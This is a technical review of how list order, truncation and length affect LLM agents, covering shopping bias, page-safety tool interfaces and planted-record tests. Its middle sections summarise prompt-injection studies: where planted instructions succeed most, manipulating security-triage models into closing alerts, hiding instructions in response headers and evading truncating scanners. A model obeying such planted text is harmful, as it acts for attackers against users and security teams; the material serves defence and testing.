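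It is also hard to know when a model would rate two options as equal. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared search results that met the same requirements but came from different websites. It extended counterbalancing to whole lists by rotating them. With four results, an agent sees the orders ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC in separate runs, so each item appears once in each position. This takes four runs instead of the 24 needed for all possible orders, but B still follows A in three of the four, so rotation doesn't balance the effect of an item's neighbours.

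All 12 models in the study favoured some websites over others. Most favoured Booking.com, for example, and half avoided Expedia. The researchers looked at pairs in which one item met one requirement fewer than the other and the agent selected only one. The agent chose the worse item 68% of the time when it came from a site the model favoured and the better item came from one it avoided, but 2% of the time when the sites were reversed. A model may therefore strongly prefer one of two items that a researcher has matched, which could explain why order had so little effect in some of the experiments.

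The data support a narrower version of the explanation, in which order matters when the agent must pick exactly one option, sees the options together and has no other reason, good or bad, to prefer one. The audit's identical products at the same price met all of these conditions, and being listed first decided almost every choice. The two results that do not fit the broader explanation need a further test under the same conditions. One could repeat the citation swap with only one citation allowed per fact, and rerun the marketplace test with all the offers delivered at the same moment. If order still had no effect in either case, the narrower version would be wrong as well.

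### Who gains from setting the order

Many shops and search services sell the best positions in their results. These can still be worth buying when the customer is an agent, but their value depends on the model. In ACES, the "Sponsored" label by itself made all three models less likely to choose a product. According to the fitted model, if a product with a 10% chance of being chosen moves to the top row and receives the label, its chance rises to about 25% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 20% with GPT-4.1. With Gemini 2.5 Flash it rises only to 11%, because the label cancels most of the gain from the higher position. The "Overall Pick" label, which the shop awards, would raise the same product's chance to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model, without moving it.

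A shop's ranking gives it the most power over sellers and the least over customers when products are interchangeable. If every agent takes the first of several identical products at the same price, the shop decides which seller makes the sale, but the customer gets the same deal either way. A seller in second place can win back a price-sensitive agent with a discount of a few percent. Customers lose more when products differ in ways that are hard to compare, because position can outweigh a real difference in price or quality. If an agent hardly reacts to price, like Nova Micro, a shop could sell the most expensive of several identical products by listing it first.

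A shop that recognises which model is visiting could also arrange the page to exploit that model's bias. It might put the product with the highest margin in the top left corner for GPT-4.1 and in the second column for Claude Sonnet 4. These studies don't show that any shop does this, and a model update could make the arrangement useless. Customers would find such an arrangement hard to detect because each sees only one order.

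In a market like the simulated one, the business that replies fastest has an advantage. Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses would then invest in speed instead of better or cheaper products. The market's operator could prevent this by collecting offers for a fixed time and delivering them together. The citation experiment suggests that a higher place in an agent's search results helps a publisher much less than the 42-point gap between first and fifth place implies, at least after the agent has received the page.

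## How attackers use position and length

Sellers want a good place in a list because position can decide what an agent buys. Attackers can also exploit position and length, because strangers write much of what agents read. For example, a ticket agent reads text from anyone who files a support ticket. An attacker might want the agent to obey an instruction hidden in that ticket, overlook a true report such as ticket 37, or load a harmful file that a security scanner has only partly read.

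### Planting instructions in tool output

A model receives instructions and tool results as one sequence of tokens, and no model always separates them correctly. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, planting text in data that they want the agent to follow as an instruction. For example, a ticket might contain an instruction to change another customer's account. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent follows the planted instruction.

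Two studies compared the start, middle and end of a text as places for an injection. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *LongPIBench*, gave a model 100 long synthetic documents for each of four tasks, such as deciding whether to approve a code change. The model read each document in one pass and had no tools. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where You Inject Matters*, tested agents on 30 tasks that involved many files, messages and web pages. They kept the planted text identical and counted only the runs in which the agent had read it. These are the attack success rates in percent:

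| Task and model | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review, Llama-3.1-8B | 53 | 85 | 87 |
| Email summary, Llama-3.1-8B | 62 | 71 | 70 |
| Paper review, Llama-3.1-8B | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| Résumé screening, Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Tool use, GPT-4o | 39.5 | 40.1 | 51.2 |
| Office applications, GPT-5.4 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 5.7 |
| Coding, GPT-5.4 | 12.6 | 11.1 | 13.0 |

Attacks placed at the end worked at least as well as those placed at the start, and 34 points better in code review, where the model approved 13% of the changes without an attack. The results don't show a U-shaped curve like the one from 2023, since in the long documents the middle worked about as well as the end. But position may not explain the whole difference, because the places in those documents also differed in kind. For email, the "middle" was inside an attachment, while the start and end were sentences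 in the message itself.

With GPT-5.4, moving the text from start to end added only 0.4 points in coding and 3.4 in office applications. Other tests of newer models also found small position effects, although the rows in the table also differ in task. Newer models can still be vulnerable in long documents. A similar attack on GPT-5.6 succeeded in an average of 61% of cases across the four document tasks, but the position figures for those tasks come only from Llama.

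*ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern within individual tool results, where planted text was more effective in later fields. The paper shows the size of the difference only in a chart. It tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 87 tasks across 28 generated simulations of services such as a hospital billing system. Because a tool normally prints its fields in a fixed order, an attacker could learn which writable field comes last. A harness that keeps only the start of a result might happen to remove that field and the planted text in it.

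In coding tasks, the type of file mattered far more than where in the file an instruction appeared. GPT-5.4 followed instructions planted in README or TODO files 2.6 times as often as those planted in code or data files. This is understandable, since people do put project instructions in READMEs. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened README and TODO files in under 5% of its runs, so it rarely encountered text planted there.

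The form of an injection matters on web pages too. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested six models on copies of popular websites. The attacks succeeded in 25% of runs on average, and button attacks were more than three times as effective as link attacks.

Users often get no warning when an attack fails. In the tool-use tests by Guo and colleagues, GPT-5.4 explicitly rejected the planted text in only a third of failed attacks. In the rest, it carried on with its task.

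### Early or late in a task

Mou and colleagues also found that planted text worked better when the agent came across it at an early step. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, reports a steep decline over the first few tool results. GPT-4o-mini worked through 20 scenarios, each of which called for three tools, and the planted text was in a different tool result each time. These are the outcomes of the 20 runs per position:

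| Result containing the text | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent followed the text | 12 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent reached it but did not follow it | 6 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Agent finished before reaching it | 2 | 13 | 13 | 16 | 19 |

The attack's success rate against GPT-4o-mini falls from 60% to zero as the planted text moves to later results, mostly because the agent finished before reaching it. When the agent did reach the text, it followed it in 12 of 18 runs at the first result, 4 of 7 at the second and 2 of 7 at the third. These samples are too small to show that GPT-4o-mini resists later instructions better. Claude Haiku 4.5 never followed the planted text, but in 9 of the 20 runs with the text in the first result, it called no tools and so never saw the text.

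Rashidi points out that cleaning only the first tool result would have prevented 12 of the 18 successful attacks. This would be weak protection in practice, because the study spread its attacks evenly over five positions, whereas a real attacker who knew about the defence would target a later position. Agents on longer tasks also read far more than three results.

Guo and colleagues had an agent read four office applications in all 24 possible orders, 1,440 runs in total, and found that order had almost no effect on success rates. Their result may differ from those of the other two studies because they counted only text that the agent had read. An early position may help an attacker mainly by making the agent more likely to read the text at all. That explains most of the decline in Rashidi's study, but it is less certain for ToolHazard, which used only places that an agent had visited in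 a trial run without an attack. Success rates in the office applications were also mostly low, which makes a modest effect of order hard to detect.

Unlike planted instructions, the misleading documents given to research agents worked best when they arrived just before the final report.

### Long documents weaken defences

The attacks in *LongPIBench* hardly needed long documents to succeed, but some of the defences needed short ones. To isolate the effect of length, Liu and colleagues gave the model either a paper's abstract, the abstract and two more sections, or the full paper. These are the attack success rates in percent:

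| Defence | Abstract | Abstract and two sections | Full paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 93 | 98 |
| PromptLocate | 13 | 19 | 45 |
| MetaSecAlign 8B | 0 | 2 | 78 |

PromptLocate tries to find the planted passage and remove it before the model reads the document. MetaSecAlign 8B is a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to ignore instructions in data. A developer who tested it only on abstracts would have found no successful attacks. It is not known why defences work less well on longer documents. The extra text may dilute the signal a defence relies on, or the defence may weaken because the planted text is further from the trusted instructions.

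Detectors, which only report whether a text contains an injection, either missed many attacks in long documents or flagged many clean ones. On the synthetic papers, Meta's Prompt Guard missed 62% of the attacks. Its successor missed none but flagged 75% of the clean papers. Checking a document in smaller pieces reduced the misses but caused more false alarms, partly because each piece is another chance for a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of clean pieces, and its errors are independent, it will flag a clean document of 100 pieces about 63% of the time (1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63).

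Mou and colleagues report that attacks succeeded less often when tools returned JSON or a similar structured format instead of plain text. Training on simulated attacks also helped, but how much it added to training on clean tasks alone depended on the benchmark. On the researchers' own benchmark, the success rate against Qwen3-8B was 36% before training, 19% after clean training and 18% after training with attacks. On AgentDojo, an independent benchmark, the rates were 29%, 27% and 18%.

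### Logs that attackers help to write

Security teams use language models to read logs and alerts. Attackers write some of this text, because servers record the web addresses they request and the usernames they try. They can use these fields to put instructions for the model in the same logs that record their attack.

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) had GPT-4o-mini classify synthetic log entries, summarise them or recommend a response. Each test included 120 entries that recorded an attack and contained planted text meant to make the attack look harmless. The researchers tried four techniques for writing this text against four levels of protection. In the table, the middle column gives the average success rate over all techniques and tasks. The last column averages the success rates of the most successful technique for each of the three tasks.

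| Protection | All techniques, % | Best technique per task, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 67.7 |
| Tags that mark each field as untrusted data | 17.3 | 43.0 |
| Tags and a keyword filter | 13.2 | 26.0 |
| Tags and a fixed set of possible answers | 11.8 | 30.3 |

The fall from 26.6% to 11.8% overstates the protection, because two of the four techniques rarely or never worked. An attacker who knew the best technique for each task would still succeed about 30% of the time against the fixed answers, and slightly less often against the keyword filter. The study did not test the filter and the fixed answers together.

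Summaries were the easiest to manipulate. Without protection, text that imitated the log system's formatting succeeded in 96% of cases. The model never explicitly called the attack benign in these summaries, but it left the attack out, played it down or concluded that no action was needed. Software that looks only for the label "benign" would miss this manipulation. The study tested planted instructions on a single model, one log entry at a time, so it did not measure the effect of volume.

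Attackers may not need instructions. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated the network of a large technology company, where detection software groups suspicious events into alerts and a model decides which alerts to close. Planted instructions made Gemini 3.1 flash-lite close only one alert and Gemini 4 none. Innocent explanations, such as a claim of authorised maintenance, worked much better, and a filter that looks for instructions won't catch them. An automated attacker that saw only the model's verdict and could try again got flash-lite to close 22% of the alerts at the first attempt and 56% within eight. These figures exclude alerts the model closed without any manipulation. With Gemini 4, the attacker succeeded in 17% at the first attempt, and three more attempts did not increase that share.

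Even without any manipulation, the models in one set of tests closed every alert for 31% to 44% of the attacks that earlier software had detected. Canale's remedy is a fixed policy outside the model that sends the riskiest alerts straight to human analysts and lets the model close the others only when it reports high confidence. In three simulated periods with this policy and better detection software, 102 of 127 detected attacks reached an analyst regardless of what the model decided. Gemini 4 removed none of the other 25 from the analysts' queue, but it removed four attacks in three new periods.

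### Burying an event among harmless ones

An attacker could also try to hide an event by surrounding it with harmless activity. Extra records can push the record of that event past a harness's size limit or onto a page the agent never requests. For example, if the ticket tool listed the newest tickets first, 250 new routine complaints would move ticket 37 from the first page to the sixth. Even if the record reaches the prompt, the model has to find it among many others.

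Security logs are long enough for this to be a concern. *HIDBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting intrusions from a computer's logs, notes that such datasets usually contain millions of events, too many for a million-token context window, and that harmless events often dominate any slice of them. *From Alerts to Intelligence* (2025) cites a test in which GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.1% to 69.7% as its input grew from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. Neither finding involves an attacker deliberately adding events, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

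Canale's simulation comes closest to measuring the effect of volume. Its model receives at most 25 of the events behind an alert. With a limit of ten false alarms a day, one detection pipeline found 62% of the attacks, but only 32% when Canale multiplied the company's population and traffic by ten. In another test, the company installed 300 new harmless programs a day, and the detection of attacks that used new malicious programs fell from 70% to 5%, because the software gives less weight to warning signs that occur often. Ordinary activity, rather than an attacker, caused these losses, and they happened before a language model read anything.

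An attacker could plausibly hide an event by burying it in a long log, but no published experiment appears to have done this on purpose and measured how often an AI agent misses the event. Flooding a log may also draw attention, since a sudden rise in activity is suspicious. An experiment would have to record whether the event reached the agent's prompt, to distinguish events the agent never received from those it received but missed.

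### When a scanner reads less than the agent

Some agents can load "skills", which are packages of instructions and code that other people publish, often on public marketplaces. Scanners check these packages for harmful content. Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (June 2026) reports that one marketplace's scanner truncated long files and so missed harmful content.

Here the scanner, rather than the agent, receives only part of the output. Size limits vary so much that a scanner and an agent from different developers are unlikely to stop at the same point. If the agent reads further than the scanner, it reads text that hasn't been checked.

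A person who reviews a web page can miss planted instructions, just as the scanner can. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found instructions in the response headers of about 55% of the affected pages it identified. Headers are information that a server sends along with a page. Browsers do not display them, so someone looking at the page would not see the instructions, and a scanner that reads only the body of the page would also miss them. Whether an agent receives them depends on the harness.

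A harness should check the same bytes that the agent will read, and refuse anything the scanner cannot check in full. For tool results, it can run the check last, on the exact text about to enter the prompt. If the agent can later open the rest of a file, the harness has to check that part too. For packages, it can store a fingerprint of the version that passed and compare it before loading, in case someone has changed the file since. A file that exceeds the scanner's limit should fail the check, even if the part that the scanner read was harmless.

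This rule means rejecting some legitimate long files. Checking them in pieces would avoid that, but would cause the false alarms that Liu and colleagues observed. Even a complete check can give the wrong verdict, since a scanner that uses a language model can read every byte and still accept an innocent explanation, as the triage models did. Trail of Bits therefore advises organisations to let their agents install skills only from curated collections, where someone they trust controls what is added.

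## Tool interfaces that show the agent what is missing

An agent can request the rest of a result only if something in its prompt indicates that there is more. Tool and harness developers decide whether to include a line count, a cursor, a file path or no indication. Products differ a good deal, and researchers have compared only a few of the possible designs.

### SWE-agent's window and its search limit

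The best-known comparison comes from Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*. They argued that a language model is a new kind of user and needs an interface of its own, much as programmers need a code editor. Their file viewer never printed a whole long file. It showed at most 100 lines and counted the others, as in this invented example:

```
[File: billing/export_notes.py (900 lines total)]
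(400 lines above)
401: def export(notebook):
...
500:     return archive
(400 lines below)
```

The agent could scroll or jump to a line number. The search tool listed matches only if there were 50 or fewer. Otherwise, it returned a suggestion to use a more specific query. When a command printed nothing, the agent received a message that it had run successfully without output, which distinguished an empty result from a failure.

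Yang and colleagues then changed one part at a time and ran GPT-4 Turbo on 300 programming tasks:

| Version | Tasks solved, % |
|---|---|
| Complete SWE-agent | 18.0 |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3 |
| Viewer shows the entire file | 12.7 |
| No special search commands | 15.7 |
| Search shows one match at a time | 12.0 |
| Prompt keeps all old outputs, not only the last five | 15.0 |

Showing one match at a time, as many text editors do, was worse than having no search commands. The agent tended to call `next` until it had seen every match, which could use up its context window or its budget of $4 per task. In the later middleware logs, by contrast, no agent ever requested a second part.

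These well-known differences are uncertain. The agent solved 43 tasks with the 30-line window and 54 with the 100-line window. If we treat the runs as independent samples, that gap is little more than one standard error. By the same rough calculation, only the loss from showing one match at a time is statistically significant, and only barely. Every version was tested on the same tasks, so a paired analysis might give a clearer answer.

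Newer coding agents need fewer of these interface features. *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction* (Xiao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that mini-SWE-agent, a pared-down successor with only basic tools for editing files and running shell commands, solved 65% of SWE-bench Verified with Claude 4 Sonnet. That score isn't comparable with those in the table, which come from a different selection of tasks. Models now often choose for themselves which lines to read. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, observed that GPT-5 in Codex strictly limited its own reading with commands such as `sed -n`, which prints a chosen range of lines. A model that asks for lines 10 to 20 has that range in its prompt, but it depends on a notice to learn about cuts made by the harness.

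In Claude Code, a notice that the agent has seen only part of a file can also affect whether it may edit that file. The editing tool can require the agent to have read a file before changing it, and according to Anthropic, a partial read doesn't count. This requirement always applies to older models, while newer ones may edit unread files under certain conditions.

### Page safety

*Stratum*, published in October 2026 by the researchers who studied the kernel-trace agent, turns such notices into a fixed contract. Stratum stores knowledge about a code repository, including notes from earlier sessions, and a coding agent reaches it through nine tools. The contract, which the researchers call page safety, forbids any of these tools to truncate silently. Applied to the ticket list, a response might look like this:

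```
{"page": 1, "total_pages": 6, "has_more": true,
 "budget_remaining": 84000,
 "hint": "Page 1/6; tickets 1-50, oldest first",
 "content": [ ...50 tickets... ]}
```

The agent can work out from `page` and `total_pages` that five more calls would complete the list. `has_more` shows that pages remain without the agent having to compare the two numbers, and it would still work for a tool that doesn't know the total. The remaining token budget shows whether the agent has room to continue. At about 7,500 tokens per page, the other five pages would take 37,500 of the 84,000 tokens left.

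The hint describes where content is. The example in *Stratum* is "Page 2/3; create() is on this page", which could let an agent looking for that function stop after page two. Such hints work well for code because functions have names. For tickets, a program can state the range of numbers on a page, but it can't point to the missing notes in ticket 37 unless something has already read and understood the messages.

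The contract also covers only Stratum's own tools. A harness with a lower limit could still cut their responses, so it is safer to put the page fields before the content, as in the example. If the harness kept only the start of a response, the agent would lose some tickets but could still see from the page fields that they exist.

The evaluation doesn't isolate the benefit of page safety. Claude Sonnet investigated eight real bugs and saved notes on them, and the smaller Claude Haiku then had to name the file responsible for each bug in a fresh session. Haiku succeeded in 21 of 24 trials with the notes. Without them, it succeeded in 6 of 24 and typically used up its 16 rounds of tool calls. Both groups had the same tools with the same page fields, so the difference measures the value of the notes. A third condition, with the whole repository in the prompt, succeeded in 14 of 16 trials, but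 it removed the tools along with the page fields. None of the five questions listed for future work would test the fields on their own.

The experiment with two flight reservations provides better evidence. Adding a count and a `has_more` field made premature cancellations less common among earlier models and eliminated them among the newest. To test the full contract, one could give two groups of agents the same notes and tools but remove the page fields for one group.

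### Limits in current products

OpenAI has changed Codex's output limits several times. Kellogg's thread quotes a developer's complaint that since August 2025, Codex had cut every shell or Model Context Protocol result over 256 lines or 10 KB, leaving the model the first and last 128 lines. A change dated 5 October 2025 in *Agent IDE*, a public copy of the Codex code, adds the total number of lines to a cut result. According to a comment in another change, labelled *fix*, Codex shortens only the model's version and still sends client programs the full stream. A person watching the terminal may therefore see an error message that never reached the model and wonder why the agent ignores it.

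Codex now measures results in tokens. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* lists a setting for how many tokens of each result to keep in the conversation, without a default or an explanation of what happens to the rest. A sample configuration from OpenAI sets it to 12,000. *Add model-controlled truncation for code mode results (#14258)* describes a default limit of 10,000 tokens on the combined output of a program that the model writes to call several tools. The model can change this limit, and a shortened result includes its original length and a marker with the number of tokens removed.

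One limit rarely suits every tool. *Codex CLI v0.152.0 Stable* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Codex added separate limits for individual Model Context Protocol tools in September 2026, and gives the examples of 80,000 tokens for a code search and 4,000 for a list of chat channels. Claude Code has let a tool's author set the limit since April 2026, according to the newsletter Claude Code Cheat Sheet (*Claude Code v2.1.91*, 2026). The author can declare that a tool needs up to 500,000 characters, for example to return a full database schema, and this value replaces the default of 25,000 tokens for text.

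Claude Code saves oversized results from such tools to a file, but it apparently used to refuse them. A help page from Xpoz, a social media data service, quotes an error message about a result of 25,013 tokens, 13 over the limit. The agent received none of the result, only advice to use pagination, filtering or a limit parameter. Refusing the whole result is crude, but the agent can't mistake an error for a complete answer.

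Claude Code's interface is weakest when a command fails with long output. A test run with failing tests normally ends with exit code 1, which Claude Code treats as an error. It makes exceptions for a few commands such as `grep` and `diff`, where that code can mean that nothing matched or that files differ. After a long failed test run, the agent receives only the excerpt described earlier, with no path to the rest. Claude Code takes the excerpt from a window of 30,000 characters by default, and Anthropic doesn't specify which part of a longer log the window covers. A user can enlarge the window, and an agent can avoid the problem by redirecting the test output to a file.

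Other parts of Claude Code handle missing results more carefully. If the agent asks for search matches beyond the last one, it receives "No entries at this offset", which it is unlikely to confuse with a search that found nothing. Since version 2.1.208, match counts have included matches left out of the list. Earlier counts covered only the listed matches, so an agent could have mistaken a partial count for the total. When a subagent reaches its turn limit, Claude Code marks its answer as partial, and the main agent can let it continue. Answers from the kernel-trace agent's workers had no such marker.

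Smaller projects show how much the choice depends on the expected output. An example shell tool in a course from Vercel, a web hosting company, keeps only the last 5,000 characters, which suits a failed build. From the page of 50 tickets, it would keep the cursor and about eight tickets, but not ticket 37. In mux, a coding agent from the company Coder, ammar-agent replaced plain truncation with a marker that gives the path to a file containing the full output, so that nobody has to repeat a resource-intensive command to see it. A change titled *bash*, made to another small agent, combines most of these ideas by reporting the output's size, line count and saved file path, then showing the first and last lines.

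| Interface | Date | Limit | What the agent receives beyond it | How it can get the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, file viewer | 2024 | 100 lines | 100 lines and counts of those above and below | Scroll or jump to a line |
| SWE-agent, search | 2024 | 50 matches | No matches, and advice to narrow the query | Search again |
| Codex, tool results | August to November 2025 | 256 lines or 10 KB | First and last 128 lines, with a total from October | Run a narrower command |
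| Codex, programs that call tools | Undated | 10,000 tokens by default | Shortened text, original length and amount removed | Raise the limit or print less |
| Claude Code, successful command | 2026 | About 30,000 characters | A preview and a file path | Open or search the file |
| Claude Code, failed command | 2026 | About 10,000 characters | Beginning and end | Run the command again |
| Claude Code, search by file name | 2026 | 100 files, sorted by modification time | 100 files and a truncation flag | Narrow the pattern |
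| Claude Code, Model Context Protocol tools | 2026 | 25,000 tokens by default | A reference to a saved file | Open or search the file |
| Stratum | October 2026 | One page | Page fields, budget and hint | Request the next page |

### What the protocol leaves to tool authors

The 2025 versions of the Model Context Protocol specified pagination only for a server's catalogues, such as its lists of tools and resources. The server chooses the page size and includes a `nextCursor` if more items remain, so a missing cursor means the list is complete. No such rule applied to the results of tool calls. The developer of `list_tickets` could include a cursor, a count, both or neither and still comply. This freedom probably explains some of the silent limits that Zhao and colleagues found in their survey of lookup tools.

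If users often see size warnings, Anthropic advises them to ask the server's author to add pagination. Its guide to writing tools also recommends that truncated results include instructions, such as to make several narrow searches instead of one broad one. SWE-agent's search limit and the error that Xpoz quotes also steer the agent toward narrower requests.

This advice works when the agent knows which words to search for. An agent looking for a function called `create` can safely narrow its query, but one looking for reports of lost data might filter the tickets for "lost" and never receive ticket 37. The ticket tool's notice should instead state that 250 tickets remain unread and that a filter matches only exact words. If the agent is filtering on a field with definite values, such as the customer's plan, the notice could suggest checking every page with a program.

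### Removing output after the agent has read it

Xiao and colleagues (September 2025) remove text that is already in the prompt, whereas everything described so far concerns results before they enter it. They inspected 100 records of a coding agent's work and found waste in almost all of them: irrelevant output, repeated text, and files that the agent had opened and no longer needed. An average task added 48,400 tokens to the prompt over 40 steps, 30,400 of them from tools. Because the harness resends earlier steps with each query, the model processed about a million tokens per task.

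AgentDiet, a system by Xiao and colleagues, has a second, cheaper model rewrite old steps. In their illustrative settings, when the agent reaches step 20, the cheaper model receives steps 17 to 20 and may shorten only step 18. AgentDiet skips steps that are already short. In one example, a test run produced 1,995 tokens, of which 1,714 listed individual tests, nearly all of which had passed. The 259-token rewrite kept the only failing test and replaced the list with a note that the omitted tests had mostly passed.

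With two models on two benchmarks, AgentDiet reduced input tokens by 40% to 60% and total cost by 21% to 36%, while the agents performed about as well as before. Cost fell less than input because the second model also costs money, and because changing an earlier step invalidates the stored calculations for everything after it. The researchers first gave the agent a tool for erasing its own old steps, but it often continued with its task instead, even when explicitly told to use the tool, so the harness decides when to shorten a step.

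The cheaper model may delete evidence that the agent needs later. While writing their prompt, Xiao and colleagues saw the model delete too much in some test cases and revised the instructions until it stopped. Shortening test results to "mostly passed" also leaves the agent unable to tell whether a particular test ran. Deleting text that looks out of date is the greatest risk, because that judgement depends on the agent having found the right item. If the ticket agent settles on ticket 12, with its "lost" password, the other 49 tickets look unnecessary, and the cheaper model could delete them, including ticket 37.

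Unchanged scores on coding benchmarks are weak evidence that omitting tool output is safe, because a coding agent can reopen a file or repeat a test. An agent that reads a live feed or a changing database may not get the same result twice. Saving the full output and adding its path to the note about the omission would let the agent retrieve it, though agents do not always open such files.

### A test with a planted record

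A team can find out what its own agent misses by planting one record and tracking it. For the ticket agent, the test could work as follows:

1. Write a ticket that answers the question but shares no keywords with it, such as a complaint that half of a notebook vanished after an export. Give it a unique order number, and make sure that no other ticket reveals the same fact.
2. In a copy of the database, put it first, in the middle and last on page one, then on page two. Leave everything else unchanged.
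3. Store the tool's full output, every prompt exactly as the model receives it, every tool call and the final answer.
4. Search the prompts for the order number. If it is missing, check whether the prompt contained a cursor, a count or a file path, and whether the agent followed it.

With these records, the team can classify each failed run as a delivery, follow-up or reading loss. A ticket that never arrived counts as a follow-up loss only if the prompt contained one of the signs in step 4. If the harness compacts or rewrites old steps, the team needs to check the last prompt before the answer separately.

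The following numbers are invented. A team runs each position 40 times with two harnesses, both limited to 12,000 characters per result. One uses a prefix slice. The other uses a row-aware cut, which drops whole tickets. Its output includes the cursor and a note about the 31 omitted tickets, and the agent can request those tickets in smaller pages.

| Harness and position | Ticket delivered at once | Delivered on request | Used in the answer | Delivery losses | Follow-up losses | Reading losses |
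|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slice, first | 40 | 0 | 38 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Slice, middle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Slice, last | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Slice, page two | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Note, first | 40 | 0 | 38 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Note, middle | 0 | 30 | 28 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Note, last | 0 | 31 | 30 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Note, page two | 0 | 22 | 21 | 0 | 18 | 1 |

The agent found the ticket in 38 of 160 runs with the slice and in 117 of 160 with the note. Once the ticket had arrived, the agent used it 95% of the time with either harness, so the improvement came from the ticket arriving more often, not from the model being more attentive. Of the 43 failures that remained with the note, 37 were follow-up losses, so an instruction to read every page would be a better next step than a model that reads more carefully.

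Forty runs are more than enough to find a delivery loss like this one, since the slice removes the same tickets every time. The team could also find it without a model, by passing stored results through the harness. Small position effects are much harder to detect. If a model uses the ticket 98% of the time in one position and 96% in another, the team would need about 1,100 runs per position to detect the difference reliably, counting only runs in which the ticket reached the model.

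Two control conditions make the results easier to interpret. In one, the planted ticket is the only ticket, which shows whether the model recognises it as a report of lost data. In the other, no ticket reports lost data, and the team logs how many of the six pages the agent reads before answering that none does. If it stops after the first page, its answer is correct only by luck. The test is worth repeating whenever the model, the harness or the tool changes, because an update can change a limit without the team noticing.
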